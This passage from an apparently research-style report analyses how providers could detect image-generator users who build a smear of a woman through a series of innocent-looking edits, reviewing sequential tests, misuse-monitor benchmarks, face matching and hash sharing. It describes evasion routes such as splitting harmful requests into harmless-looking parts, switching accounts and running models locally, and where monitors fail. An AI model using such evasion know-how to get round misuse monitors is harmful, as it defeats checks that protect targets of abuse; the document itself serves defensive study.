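The calculation treats the five requests as independent evidence, but they are related, so multiplying their ratios counts the theme of drinking several times. Someone who has asked for a glass in a woman's hand and her head on a desk is probably making a picture about drinking, and a dented car fits that picture whether it is for a smear or a leaflet. Suppose the provider measured the car's ratio of 4 across all its users, most of whom were editing holiday photos. Among people already making a drinking scene, the ratio might be only 2, because many of the innocent ones want a car too. If the ratios for the pupils and the date stamp fall to 2 and 1.5 for the same reason, the product is 36 instead of 1,008, and the chance of abuse is about 3.5% instead of 50%.

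The test works even when requests are not independent, as long as each ratio compares how often abusive and innocent users make a request *after the same earlier requests*. The error comes from measuring each request separately, which can also understate the evidence. Pupils and glasses of wine are each common in innocent pictures, but few people want both in one picture, so the pair may be stronger evidence than the product of their separate ratios. In a perfect decomposition, where every request is equally common in both kinds of series, each separate ratio is 1 and the product stays at 1.

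No published work appears to give such ratios for image requests, and there are too many possible histories for a provider to tabulate a ratio for each. A judge that reads the whole record can roughly estimate the combined evidence without multiplying ratios, but its score is not a probability. The provider can still set a workable limit by running the monitor on complete innocent sessions and choosing the score at which it flags the tolerated share of them. A tolerated rate of one in a thousand requires a lot of data, because even 10,000 innocent sessions would produce only about ten false alarms.

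### Sessions with no fixed end

Wald's lower limit can cause the test to clear a long session too early. An abuser could begin with ten ordinary edits, such as brighter light or a tidier background. If each has a ratio of 0.7, the product falls to about 0.03, crossing the lower limit on the way, and the test clears the series before the smear begins. Without the lower limit, Dana's five requests would still bring the product to only about 28, far below 900.

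A related method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, removes this credit for good behaviour. It adds logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying ratios, and never lets the total fall below zero. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, used it to detect text conversations in which a user gradually talks a language model into a harmful answer:

*G*ₜ = max(0, *G*ₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ)

*G*ₜ is the total after turn *t*, Λₜ is the logarithm of the odds that the turn is risky, and κ is the average of Λₜ in harmless conversations. The alarm goes off when *G*ₜ reaches a set limit. Ten dull edits would leave the total at or near zero, so the smear would count almost in full. However, Wald's guarantee no longer applies, because the total keeps restarting from zero and a long enough innocent session will probably cross any limit.

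SafeDream raised its alarm 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the harmful answer on average, depending on the test set. Five guardrails that judged each turn separately were late on average, by up to 0.89 turns. SafeDream also flagged 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations. Much of its early warning came from simulating how the conversation would continue with an attacker and with a harmless user. It did this when the total was high but not conclusive, and raised the alarm if the two simulations differed enough. SafeDream uses the internal activity of the model it protects, so a provider could try something similar on its own image generator, but an outside judge could not.

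Averaging the scores of all turns is a poor alternative because, as Corll notes in *Peak + Accumulation* (2026), an average gives twenty suspicious turns the same score as one. Corll's formula combines the highest score of any turn, how persistent the suspicious turns are, and how many kinds of suspicious content appear. It needs no language model, and it caught 90.8% of 588 attacks while flagging 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations. At those rates, if one conversation in a thousand were abusive, only about 7% of the conversations it flagged would be abusive. The attacks and the harmless conversations also came from different collections, which may have made them easier to tell apart. The formula would be of little use in Dana's case, because it adds up suspicious patterns in individual messages, and her five requests contain none.

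### Scoring the time of the first flag

Yan and colleagues treat an earlier alarm as a better one as long as false alarms stay low. Pramod and colleagues also count an alarm as a failure if it comes too early. Their benchmark, from October 2026, uses 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks that earlier researchers had split into separate requests. The harmful tasks have between three and thirteen requests each, with a median of seven. Gemma 4, an openly available Google model, played an AI agent that carries out the requests, and it also invented the results of the agent's searches, emails and other actions. A harder version of each harmful task has harmless requests mixed in. (Another part of the benchmark covers malicious instructions hidden in the material that an agent reads.)

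The *harm window* opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself and closes when it carries out the user's goal. In one example, the user wants to steal a company's financial data. The agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and sends the stolen data at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to message 68, so a flag at message 14 is early and a flag at message 71 is late. The median window is 10 messages long.

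The table shows five of the monitors, with Gemma 4 as the judge. Each could flag at most 10% of the harmless tasks. The last column gives the share of harmful tasks in which the first flag fell inside the window.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC | Recall | First flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole history | The intent of all the requests together | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
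| The whole history | The agent's current action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotes that a model picks from the history | How suspicious the quotes are | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |
| User messages and tool results | The probability of a harmful goal | 0.945 | 94.4% | 13.6% |

The monitor that read the whole history and judged the user's intent had the best AUC and recall in the table, but its timing was among the worst. A provider that looked only at AUC would choose it. Even the design with the best timing raised its first flag within the window only about half the time, and with a different judge, Qwen3.6, the best result was 53.8%.

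These timing figures are also optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues picked the best threshold for each monitor after seeing the test results. When they set the thresholds in advance using a separate set of harmless tasks, the design that uses quotes fell from 49.5% to 37.8%, and the one that judges intent from the whole history fell from 16.6% to 3.8%. The lower figures are more realistic, because a real provider has to choose its threshold in advance.

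The 10% allowance for false alarms is also generous. If one series in a thousand is abusive, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right, even at the highest recall in the table. Most of the main designs could not get their false-positive rate down to 2%, because they gave too many harmless tasks the top score. A coarse scale makes this worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored a sample of the tasks in whole numbers from 1 to 10. When it read the whole history for intent, a threshold of 9 flagged 13.7% of the harmless tasks, while the next setting, 10, flagged none but caught only 55% of the harmful ones. The Dana calculation assumed a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which these monitors do not come close to.

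### Why the flags come early

Almost all the mistimed flags came before the window opened. With thresholds fixed in advance, the monitor that judged intent from the whole history flagged 88.8% of the harmful tasks early and 1.1% late, and missed 6.3%. No design flagged more than about 3% of the tasks late.

Some of these early flags look reasonable. Of the 21 that Pramod and colleagues examined, 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting the deceptive email or looking up a private individual, which they deliberately define as coming before the window. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the window should have opened sooner, and only one had no basis.

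The whole-history monitor also lost credit because it often flagged the user's request one message before the agent acted on it, and the window can open only on an agent's message. When Pramod and colleagues counted only scores on the agent's messages, the monitor's share of well-timed flags rose from 16.6% to 41.0%, almost as high as for the version that judged the agent's action. An image monitor should flag the request, because it has to decide before the picture exists. For a provider, 41.0% is therefore a fairer guide to this design than 16.6%, though the share was 16.1% with the threshold fixed in advance.

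A second benchmark, *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tested 16 language models as monitors on 1,139 simulated tasks in which a careless agent drifts towards an accident or other harm. The window for stepping in opens at the first visible sign of risk, so anything before it should look normal. The models still interrupted before that point in 46.6% of cases on average, and too late in only 0.4%, which suggests that the early flags are not only a matter of definition. The best model, GPT-4o, stopped inside the window and named the right kind of risk in 40.7% of cases. It may have had an advantage because it drafted the labels that mark the windows, although people checked them.

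Sun, Zhou and colleagues found that many smaller models reacted to alarming words. When the researchers replaced those words with neutral ones, the smaller models lost most of their ability to anticipate harm, while the leading commercial models kept theirs. Monitors that use smaller models may therefore miss cases like Dana's, where the requests contain no alarming words.

Both benchmarks use simulated text agents, and the evidence from Pramod and colleagues has further weaknesses. One Gemma model generated every reply and tool result with the harmful goal visible to it, so the simulated agent sometimes acted on the goal sooner than the requests called for. This probably matters little for detection, since results hardly changed when the team regenerated 50 tasks without showing the model the goal. The labels are less certain, because a language model labeled where each window opens, and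 a second model chose exactly the same message in only 27 of 40 cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether an action was harmful at all, which would be even harder to settle for a picture that harms someone's reputation.

### What a refused request means

When an image generator refuses a request, the monitor has to decide whether that request still counts. Pramod and colleagues tested this with 1,644 copies of harmful tasks in which the agent stops and refuses. When the refusal came where the window would have opened, monitors that judged the agent's action still flagged 28% to 48% of the copies with most judge models, always because of something before the refusal. The monitor that judged intent from the whole history flagged 82% to 99% with nine of the ten judge models, and it usually gave the refusal itself a suspicion score between 8 and 9.3 out of 10. Such a monitor apparently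 treats a refusal that mentions possible fraud as confirmation that the user intends fraud.

Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because the agent never took the harmful action. They acknowledge that there are grounds for suspicion if the monitor focuses on the user, since the user did make the requests.

When an image generator refuses a request, there is no picture for the monitor to stop, so it doesn't need to interrupt. But the request is still evidence if the provider wants to know whether the user is working towards abuse.

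The refusal should add nothing to that evidence. It is another model's opinion of the same words, so counting it would count the words twice. Filters also refuse many innocent edits. But the user's next request is new evidence. Someone who asks for the same result in softer words, as the Guardian's reporters did with the hijab, is more suspicious than someone who moves on. An honest user who thinks the refusal was a mistake may do the same, so the ratio for rewording should be modest. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* includes a related signal that tracks whether a model's refusals soften over a conversation.

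The record also has to show which requests produced pictures. If the generator refused to draw the dented car, the later pictures of Dana contain no car, and a judge that read only the prompts would overestimate the harm.

### The harm window for pictures

The window for stepping in opens at the first request that would make the series seriously harmful under the four-part rule. In the Dana case, that is the fourth request, or the third on a strict view. For images, the window closes when the generator delivers the damaging picture, because the user can then save it and the provider cannot take it back.

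The window for stepping in may also close at the fourth turn. An agent that steals data has to work through several harmful steps before it reaches its goal, which is why the median window in the text benchmark is 10 messages. But a stepwise edit produces a finished picture at every turn, so once the user has the picture of Dana apparently drunk in front of pupils, they can send it to the school without a date stamp. The monitor may have only the few seconds between the fourth request and the fourth picture to step in.

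The date stamp is also the easiest of the five edits to make without a generator, since any photo editor can put a date on a picture. Wald's test with a limit of 900 stops the series at this request, when a refusal achieves the least. The limit would have to be 144 or lower to stop the series at the fourth request. At 144, the guaranteed maximum chance of stopping an innocent series rises from 1 in 900 to 1 in 144.

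A monitor has more time to step in when the harm comes from a set, because the first two pictures in Dana's set do little damage alone. It can still prevent most of the harm by stopping the third request, before the user receives the last picture needed for the false story. The user could make the missing picture elsewhere, but it would have to match the other two.

### The price of waiting

Stopping a user early is more likely to block an innocent person and gives a reviewer less evidence, but stopping late leaves the target with a picture in circulation that she may not know about. *TRACER* (2026) shows how steep this trade-off can be, using a system that predicts which dialogues between a user and a task assistant will fail. At a very low threshold, the system caught every failing dialogue but also flagged every successful one. At the study's final threshold, it flagged 14.1% of successful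 dialogues. It caught 54.0% of failing dialogues when given the whole dialogue, but only 14.1% when given the first quarter.

The provider can choose the turn at which to step in by comparing the expected harms of the two mistakes. Stepping in is worthwhile when the chance of abuse times the harm of delivering the picture exceeds the chance of innocence times the harm of interrupting. The table uses the products from the Dana example to show how much worse a delivered smear has to be than a mistaken interruption for stepping in to be worthwhile.

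| Turn | Chance of abuse | How many times worse the smear must be | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 500 | None |
| 2 | 0.6% | 167 | None |
| 3 | 2.3% | 42 | A closer check that the user doesn't notice |
| 4 | 13% | 7 | Ask about consent and purpose before delivering |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | Withhold the picture unless the answer is convincing |

A smear that could get Dana fired is surely more than seven times as bad as making a designer answer a question, so the provider should ask one at the fourth turn. It should not ask at the first turn, because the smear is probably not 500 times as bad and there is hardly anything to ask about yet. Harsher responses need stronger evidence, so the provider should set several limits, each with its own response, instead of the single upper limit in Wald's test.

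These numbers depend on the inflated product. If the product should be only 36 by the fifth turn because the requests are related, the smear has to be about 28 times as bad as the interruption to justify stepping in. Asking the user a question would still be justified, but withholding the picture from someone who had given a plausible answer might not be.

The answer to a question is also evidence. Suppose, as before, that 40% of leaflet designers can upload a signed release and 10% of abusers forge one. The ratio for a release is then 0.1/0.4, or one quarter, which at the fourth turn would lower the product from 144 to 36 and the chance of abuse from 13% to about 3.5%. The ratio for failing to produce a release is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which would raise the chance only to about 18%. The question therefore does more to clear designers who have a release than to expose abusers.

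A visible AI label is another mild response at the fourth turn, and many leaflet designers could accept it. When a picture sexualises or degrades the target, a label is not enough and the provider has to withhold the picture. Because the harm is greater, the provider should do this at a lower probability of abuse.

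## Connecting requests across sessions, accounts and pictures

The monitors described so far received all five requests about Dana in one session. Suppose the user asks for the glass and the desk on Monday, saves the picture, and uploads it to a new session on Thursday to add the car, the pupils and the date stamp. The provider may still have Monday's requests in its logs, but the monitor for Thursday's session doesn't receive them. To use them, the provider needs a record that outlasts the session and a way to tell that both sessions concern the same woman.

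### By session, by user or by target

A session record holds the prompts and pictures of one conversation, and the provider can delete it when the conversation ends. As with a series split between two services, Thursday's monitor can still detect the glass and the pose in the upload, but it has no record that the user added them, so it may misclassify the upload as a genuine photo. A harmful set is even harder to detect, because a session with only one of its pictures gives the monitor nothing to compare.

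A user record covers both cases as long as the user keeps the same account. The provider has to store at least some of the account's past prompts and pictures, and group the pictures by person. Without the grouping, unrelated edits would add up to a false case against the user. An account with 400 requests might contain a portrait of a colleague holding a glass, a dented car for an insurance claim and some pupils for a school play poster. The likelihood ratios in the earlier calculation were for requests about one target, so multiplying them across different people makes no sense.

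The second rule, for accounts that abuse many different people, also relies on the user record. This matters because repeat requesters made more than half of the confirmed Grok pictures in the Delft data. A record kept by target would miss someone who makes one degrading picture of each of fifty women, because each woman's record would have only one entry.

A target record gathers every request about one person, whoever made it. It could reveal that two strangers, a week apart, each made a degrading picture of the same woman. To keep such a record, the provider has to recognise anyone who appears in any picture, including people who have never used its service. The record would also contain many innocent requests. Dana's friends, her sister and the editor of the school newsletter might all edit photos of her, so ten pictures from ten accounts would not by themselves suggest a campaign.

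| Record | Stepwise editing | Harmful set | Series spread out | What the provider must store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session | Yes, within the session | Yes, within the session | Only what the latest upload shows | One conversation, until it ends |
| User | Yes | Yes | Across sessions, but not accounts | Part of each account's history, grouped by person |
| Target | Yes | Yes | Across sessions and accounts at one provider | A way to recognise every person depicted |

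### How to tell that two pictures show the same person

A name is the easiest clue to use. The user may type it in a prompt or leave it in a file name or caption. When a 4chan request came without a photo, Cui and colleagues extracted the name from the text and looked for a picture of that person in the same thread. Names work best for celebrities, because a generator may be able to draw them from the name alone, and people also build models to depict them. Of 1,451 explicit customised models shared on the forum, 864 each reproduced a particular person, and 98.6% of those depicted female celebrities. A generator can't draw Dana from her name, so the user has to upload a photo of her and can then write "her" instead of her name. Many people also share a name, so a match is weak evidence on its own.

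A *perceptual hash* is a short code calculated from the general pattern of a picture, so that near-copies get similar codes. An ordinary file hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. PDQ, which Facebook published in 2019, gives each picture a 256-bit code. Software compares two pictures by counting the bits that differ between their codes. Unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits, and a common rule treats 31 or fewer as a match. A smaller or more compressed copy of Dana's photo will usually match the original, but another photo of her from a different angle won't, because the hash identifies the picture rather than the person in it.

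On Thursday the user uploaded the last picture the generator had returned on Monday, so a provider that keeps hashes of its own output can link the two sessions without analysing anyone's face. The hash would still match if the user uploaded the picture from a new account.

Provenance marks record where a picture came from. Content Credentials, an industry standard, attach a signed history to the file, which can include the earlier pictures that went into it. A screenshot removes this history. Invisible watermarks, such as Google's SynthID, alter the pixels slightly and can survive many ordinary changes to the file. If a mark contains an identifier, the provider could use it to link a picture uploaded on Thursday to the requests that produced it on Monday. Within one session, the provider doesn't need these marks, because its log already records which picture each edit started from.

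A mark can help even when a provider can't see the earlier requests. Suppose the user made Monday's picture with another company's generator and it carries a mark that the second provider can read. The second provider then knows that the picture of the woman slumped over the desk is not a genuine photo, and that a date stamp would give a date to something that never happened. The leaflet designer might make the same request, but the mark rules out the many people who add dates to their real holiday photos, so the request should have a higher likelihood ratio than usual.

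If the user never names Dana, none of these methods links a photo of her from the school website to one from a friend's wedding. Linking them requires face matching. *Face Recognition* (2026), by Grother of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests face recognition systems, describes the usual steps.

1. Software finds the face in each photo and aligns it.
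2. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, called a *template*.
3. A comparison of the two templates gives a similarity score.
4. If the score reaches a threshold, the system treats the faces as the same person.

The owner of the system chooses the threshold. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) points out that the score is not a probability that the two people are the same. Each developer also uses a different scale, so a threshold copied from one product to another would be meaningless.

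### How accurate is face matching?

The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold. Raising the threshold lowers this rate but makes the system miss more pairs that show the same person. In NIST's results from March 2026, one algorithm missed 1.08% of same-person pairs among border-crossing photos at a false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. That algorithm ranked 112th of more than 350.

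Finding a face among many stored ones is harder than comparing two, because every stored face that belongs to someone else has to score below the threshold. The best systems also do this well. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that NEC's software missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a setting where one search in 1,000 for someone not in the database gave a false match. Grother stored a 2004 portrait of himself among photos of 12 million other people, and algorithms found it from pictures taken in shadow, in profile and up to 17 years later.

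Grother says that such a search will always succeed if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the database holds a photo of the person that is not too old, and the search photo is of fair quality and *not manipulated*. Edited pictures fail the last condition. The generator may redraw Dana's face slightly each time, and part of her face is hidden when her head is on a desk. NIST's figures therefore don't show how well face matching would work on the later pictures in a series. A provider can avoid some of the problem by making templates only from the photos users upload, and by using hashes or its own logs to connect the edited versions to them.

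Poor pictures also cause false matches. In one of Grother's examples, two different people get a high score because one of the faces is only 32 by 24 pixels, so a provider should not try to match tiny faces in the background of a photo. Twins and siblings get high scores even in good photos, and about 3% of Americans are twins.

False matches are also much more common in some groups than in others. In one example from NIST, searches for East Asian women produced false matches about 200 times as often as searches for European women, and searches for West African women did so about 19 times as often. The make-up of the database explains little of this, since it held only 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women, and fewer than half as many West African women. A system normally applies the same threshold to everyone because it cannot adjust to who is in the photo. If a provider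 used such an algorithm to link pictures, people who edit photos of East Asian women would face more false suspicion than others, and the women's records would contain more pictures of strangers.

### Fifty faces or ten million

The expected number of false matches in a search is the number of stored faces of other people times the false match rate. At one false match per million comparisons:

| | One user's pictures | Every user's pictures |
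|---|---|---|
| Stored faces | 50 | 10 million |
| Expected false matches per search | 0.00005 | 10 |

If the provider searched only within one account, it would expect one false match in every 20,000 searches. Each search of the global index would return about ten false matches. If the index held three real pictures of Dana and the search found all of them, only 3 of about 13 results would be of her.

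The gap is even larger when a provider looks for links among all its pictures. Suppose the 10 million faces belong to 200,000 accounts with 50 faces each. Matching only within accounts takes 1,225 comparisons per account, or 245 million in total, and should produce about 245 false links. Comparing every face with every other takes about 50 trillion comparisons and should produce about 50 million false links.

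A global index could use a stricter threshold. At one false match per 10 billion comparisons, a search of 10 million faces would give a false match once in 1,000 searches. NEC's result suggests that this is possible with good photos. If its database was about as large as the one Grother searched, its false match rate was roughly one in 12 billion. A stricter threshold would also miss more true matches, particularly among the angled, cropped or altered photos that people upload to an image generator.

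The figure for a single account is too optimistic because the people in one person's photos are often relatives, or of similar age and background, which makes false matches more likely. In another of Grother's examples, an algorithm had a nominal false match rate of 3 in 100,000, but the rate between men aged 20 to 35 from the same region varied from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550, or around 21 times the nominal rate. If the same factor applied to a nominal rate of one in a million, a search of 50 faces would give a false match about once in 1,000 searches. The rate could be much higher for a family album full of sisters.

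Even so, a mistake within one account does less harm than a mistake in a global index. The provider may put Dana and her sister in the same group, but the same user uploaded both, and a reviewer who opens the group will probably notice that it contains two women. A mistake in a global index links one user's pictures to a stranger's, and could make someone who edited a holiday photo look like part of a campaign. A global index also lets anyone with access to it find out where a given person appears. An account-level system doesn't allow that search, because it never compares one user's pictures with another's. Both kinds of system store face templates, whose legal status is a separate problem.

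A global search still seems reasonable in one case, when the person pictured complains and a reviewer checks the results. Grother distinguishes systems that accept a match automatically from investigations, in which the software lists candidates and a person reviews them. If Dana complains and sends in the fake, the provider can first look for its hash among recent output. If that fails, it can compare her face with the pictures it still holds and have a reviewer discard the ten or so strangers. It can calculate the templates for that one search and delete them afterwards.

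This would not work as a permanent check on all uploads. If 1,000 people had complained and the provider compared their faces with each of 10 million uploads a day, it would make 10 billion comparisons and get about 10,000 false matches every day.

### Keeping the most suspicious prompts

An active account soon has more history than a judge can read at once, so a user-level monitor has to select what to keep. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested one method of selection on text. (An earlier version of the paper had the title *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*.)

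The team used a language model to write harmful questions about biology and computer security. They kept a question only if capable models agreed on the answer, well-guarded models refused to answer, and weak models usually got it wrong. This left 50 biology questions out of several thousand, and 15 on security. A weak model then split each question into innocent-looking parts for a stronger model to answer. GPT-5 gave the right answer to 1.3% of the biology questions when asked directly, and splitting raised this to 45.3%. Splitting therefore helped users a lot, which makes this a realistic test for a monitor.

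For comparison, the team split questions that models answer freely, taken from an existing collection on the same subjects. A detector had to classify each prompt by the kind of question it came from. Llama Guard 3, a small safety model, scored an AUC of 0.60 on the split questions, not much better than guessing, and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules. Training on a fifth of the test prompts raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89, so split questions were still harder to detect. This setup favoured the defender, because the same model had written both the training and test prompts.

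The monitor then assessed users instead of individual prompts. The trained Llama Guard scored each of a user's 10 to 400 prompts, and the monitor kept the 30 with the highest scores. A judge model then classified the user as harmful or not based on all 30 together. With Llama Guard itself as the judge, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama 3 70B, a larger general model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Brown and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's greater ability to reason over the prompts it is given, so a record of past requests is of little use without a judge that can connect them.

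When set to catch 90% of the harmful cases, the monitor had a precision between 13% and 19%, so more than four in five flags were wrong. A provider with a different base rate of harmful cases would get a different precision. Large amounts of harmless activity weaken such monitors.

Detection could be easier or harder for pictures of a person than for biology questions. One difficulty is that the selection method assumes harmful prompts look at least slightly more suspicious on their own than harmless ones. This is plausible for biology, where even a fragment of a dangerous question may mention an unusual organism or technique, but much less so for image requests involving a glass, a desk or a date stamp. In an account with 400 requests, Dana's five might not be among the 30 most suspicious.

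Image requests are easier to select for review than split biology questions, because the requests in a series share a target. A provider can group an account's pictures by person and give the judge the five requests about Dana instead of the 30 worst prompts about anyone. Split biology questions share perhaps only a topic, which thousands of students also ask about. However, a correct answer to one of the biology questions is dangerous whoever asked for it, while the picture of Dana is harmless if she agreed to it. A high AUC on biology questions would therefore not show that a monitor could tell whether she had agreed.

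No published test appears to cover grouping requests by person. Such a test would need accounts with realistic amounts of ordinary editing, several photos of each person, and some relatives who look alike.

### What no single provider can see

A user-level monitor depends on the user keeping one account. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined person could use several, but argue that each new account may need another payment method or identity check, and that moving between accounts can itself leave unusual patterns. They also point to a hacking campaign that Anthropic disrupted partly by banning the accounts involved, even though the attackers had split their work into requests that each looked plausible on their own. Dana's case is only loosely comparable, because large hacking operations need sustained access to a strong model, while a smear takes five edits, which may fit within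 the free allowance of a new account.

When several people act together, the provider may see only one of them. On the 4chan board, requesters and makers are usually different people, and the signs of coordination are on the forum, where the provider whose service a maker uses would not see them. Cui and colleagues found that requests peaked when the most active maker opened new threads, and that makers had started all five of the busiest threads. Some makers accepted only requests about private individuals.

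The forum's users also had many alternatives. Cui and colleagues found links to file-sharing sites, private Discord and Telegram groups, and websites built for undressing people in photos, some of which charge as little as $0.06 per picture. Closing one of these places tends to move the activity elsewhere. Ding and colleagues describe how Reddit banned a sexual deepfake forum with over 90,000 subscribers in 2018, and many of its members moved to MrDeepFakes, which closed in 2025.

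When people run models at home, no provider has a record of their requests. According to Cui and colleagues, a common image model needs 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers have, and a video model needs 24. Of the 61 most active named makers, 17 also gave others practical advice, so the number of people who can work this way may grow even if those makers leave.

### Hash lists and shared signals

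Companies can make up for some of this by sharing information about pictures or accounts. The best-known scheme that a victim can start is StopNCII, which the British charity SWGfL runs for adults. The person selects an intimate picture of themselves, real or fabricated, on their own phone or computer, which calculates a hash and sends only that. Participating companies compare the hash with pictures on their platforms and can remove those that match. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs a similar service, Take It Down, for pictures of people under 18. The service is separate from the federal act of the same name.

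These schemes work well when the victim has the intimate picture that other people are copying. Private targets often don't have the picture and may not know it exists, since pictures on the 4chan board rarely left the thread where they first appeared. A hash also matches only near-copies. When someone edits a picture in steps, a version that adds only a date stamp in the corner might still match, but one with a different pose or background probably would not. The smear of Dana is not intimate, so it would not qualify for either scheme.

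A generator could also use such a list to refuse to edit matching uploads. This would stop someone from altering a known intimate picture, but not from starting with an ordinary photo of the same person, because that photo's hash is not on the list and is unrelated to the hashes that are.

Some companies share signals about accounts through Lantern, a programme that the Tech Coalition started in 2023. Members exchange details such as usernames, email addresses and hashes connected with the sexual exploitation of children, and a member that receives a signal investigates for itself before acting. This can expose a person who moves from one service to another, which a hash of a single picture cannot do. Extending Lantern to the harassment of adults would be risky. Companies largely agree on what counts as child abuse material, but they would agree much less on what counts as a smear. If one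 company wrongly flagged the leaflet designer, others might act on the error.

| Method | Who starts it | What it can match | Would it help with the smear of Dana? |
|---|---|---|---|
| StopNCII | The adult in the picture | Near-copies of one intimate picture | No |
| Take It Down service | The young person in the picture, or someone acting for them | Near-copies of one intimate picture | No |
| Lantern | A member company | Accounts and files connected with child exploitation | No |
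| Provenance marks | The generator, automatically | Pictures from generators that add a readable mark | Partly, by showing that the picture is not a real photo |

Of the four, only provenance marks could help with the smear of Dana, and they can be checked without anyone identifying her or accusing the user. But if the user emails the picture to her school, the message may not pass through any service that looks for a mark, and the head teacher would have to think of checking the file. A picture made with a model run at home may have no mark.

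## Testing the detector and handling false alarms

A provider has to measure how often its monitor is wrong, then decide what to do about the users it flags. Both tasks depend heavily on innocent series of requests, which probably far outnumber abusive ones.

### Test series that abuse nobody

Testers rarely need to make the abusive picture, because a monitor is meant to flag the series before that picture exists. They can write the five requests about Dana, generate the harmless early pictures and end the record at the request that should trigger a stop. For sexualised series, this avoids making a picture that could leak, which is a risk even when a volunteer has agreed to it.

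Testing a check on finished pictures requires finished pictures. For smears, the team can photograph adult volunteers who have agreed to the specific scenes, or it can use invented people. Volunteers are expensive, and those willing to appear drunk at work may not be typical targets. Invented faces cost less, but a judge that recognises a face as artificial may treat the picture as posing no risk to a real person. Testing with a small group of volunteers would show whether results on invented faces also hold for real ones.

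Each abusive series needs innocent twins. In Dana's case, a useful set would have four versions.

| Version | What the monitor receives | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Smear | The five requests | Stop |
| Unexplained leaflet | The same five requests | Allow |
| Documented leaflet | The same requests, a campaign brief and a release signed by Dana | Allow |
| Smear with a false document | The same requests and a release signed by someone else | Stop |

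The team should report the smear and the unexplained leaflet separately, because their records are identical. If a monitor distinguishes them better than chance, the test data contains clues to the answer, perhaps in file names or upload times. The versions with documents show whether the monitor checks a release or only reacts to its presence.

All versions of a story, and all pictures of one person, should be used either to set the threshold or to test it, not both. Otherwise the monitor may seem to generalise when the test has only repeated a story used to set the threshold. Leng and colleagues avoided this in one test by training on 30 stories and scoring the other 25 separately. Choosing a threshold after seeing the results is a similar mistake, and it accounted for about a quarter of the best timing score in the text benchmark by Pramod and colleagues.

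Pramod and colleagues also report recall at a fixed false-positive rate instead of F1, the score that combines precision and recall, because F1 changes with the share of harmful cases in the test. Their prompt-only monitor for hateful stories had an F1 of 97.7% on a test in which half the stories were hateful. A detector with the same recall and false-positive rate would have an F1 of about 10% if one series in a thousand were abusive.

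A single recall figure can also hide a group of targets whom the monitor fails to protect. The team should report recall separately for stepwise edits, harmful sets and series spread over several sessions, and split each by kind of harm (sexual, degrading or false) and kind of target. Private people need their own results, because a judge may recognise a politician and identify what would damage her. Women who wear religious dress and groups for which face matching makes more errors also need separate results. Each group needs many test series, because a monitor that catches 90 of 100 could plausibly have a true recall anywhere from 83% to 94% for that group.

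### Innocent series that look like abuse

The false-positive rate depends on which innocent series are in the test. Six kinds are worth including because they resemble abuse more closely than ordinary photo editing does.

| Innocent series | Why it resembles abuse | What could clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Family album | Many edits of one relative, some unflattering | The combined effect is mild |
| Comic | One character in a sequence that ends in humiliation or violence | The character is invented |
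| Costume design | Repeated changes to clothing, fit and exposure | A brief, or a model's release |
| Satire | A real politician in ridiculous scenes | The joke is about a public role, and nobody would take it for a photo |
| Journalism | Uploads of known fakes | The edits blur, label or compare |
| Victim gathering evidence | Many degrading pictures of one woman in one account | The edits hide or annotate, and she has reported the abuse |

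False alarms matter most when they flag a victim. A woman who uploads twenty fake images of herself to blur them for a police report leaves much the same record in a user-level monitor as a persistent abuser. If the provider suspends her, she may lose access to her evidence while the person who made the fakes keeps his account. The best clue is whether the edits add degrading content or remove or cover it.

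Account penalties can also affect people who complain. Ashley St Clair, whom Grok users had targeted, told Fortune (2026) that X took away her paid, verified status after she spoke out, and that many of the accounts targeting her were verified. Her statements don't establish why X did this.

These lookalike cases could produce most of the false alarms even if they are rare. Suppose they make up 1% of innocent series, and the monitor flags 20% of them but only 0.05% of the rest. The overall false-positive rate would be about 0.25%, which looks excellent, but four in five false alarms would come from people such as comics, costume designers and victims. A provider needs to test on both ordinary holiday photos and lookalikes, because the first test alone would miss this problem and the second alone would greatly overstate the number of false alarms.

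### What a flag means when abuse is rare

The table applies the results of two *Innocent Panels* monitors to a million series. One monitor receives only the prompts (97.3% recall), and the other also receives the user's first picture (92.6% recall). The second raised no false alarms in its test, but its long-run false-alarm rate is unlikely to be zero, so the table uses 0.3%, the more optimistic of the two upper limits given earlier.

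| Base rate | Recall and false-positive rate | Abusive series caught | Innocent series flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97.3%, 1.82% | 29,190 | 17,654 | 62% |
| 3% | 92.6%, 0.3% | 27,780 | 2,910 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 97.3%, 1.82% | 973 | 18,182 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 92.6%, 0.3% | 926 | 2,997 | 24% |
| 0.01% | 97.3%, 1.82% | 97 | 18,198 | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 92.6%, 0.3% | 93 | 3,000 | 3% |

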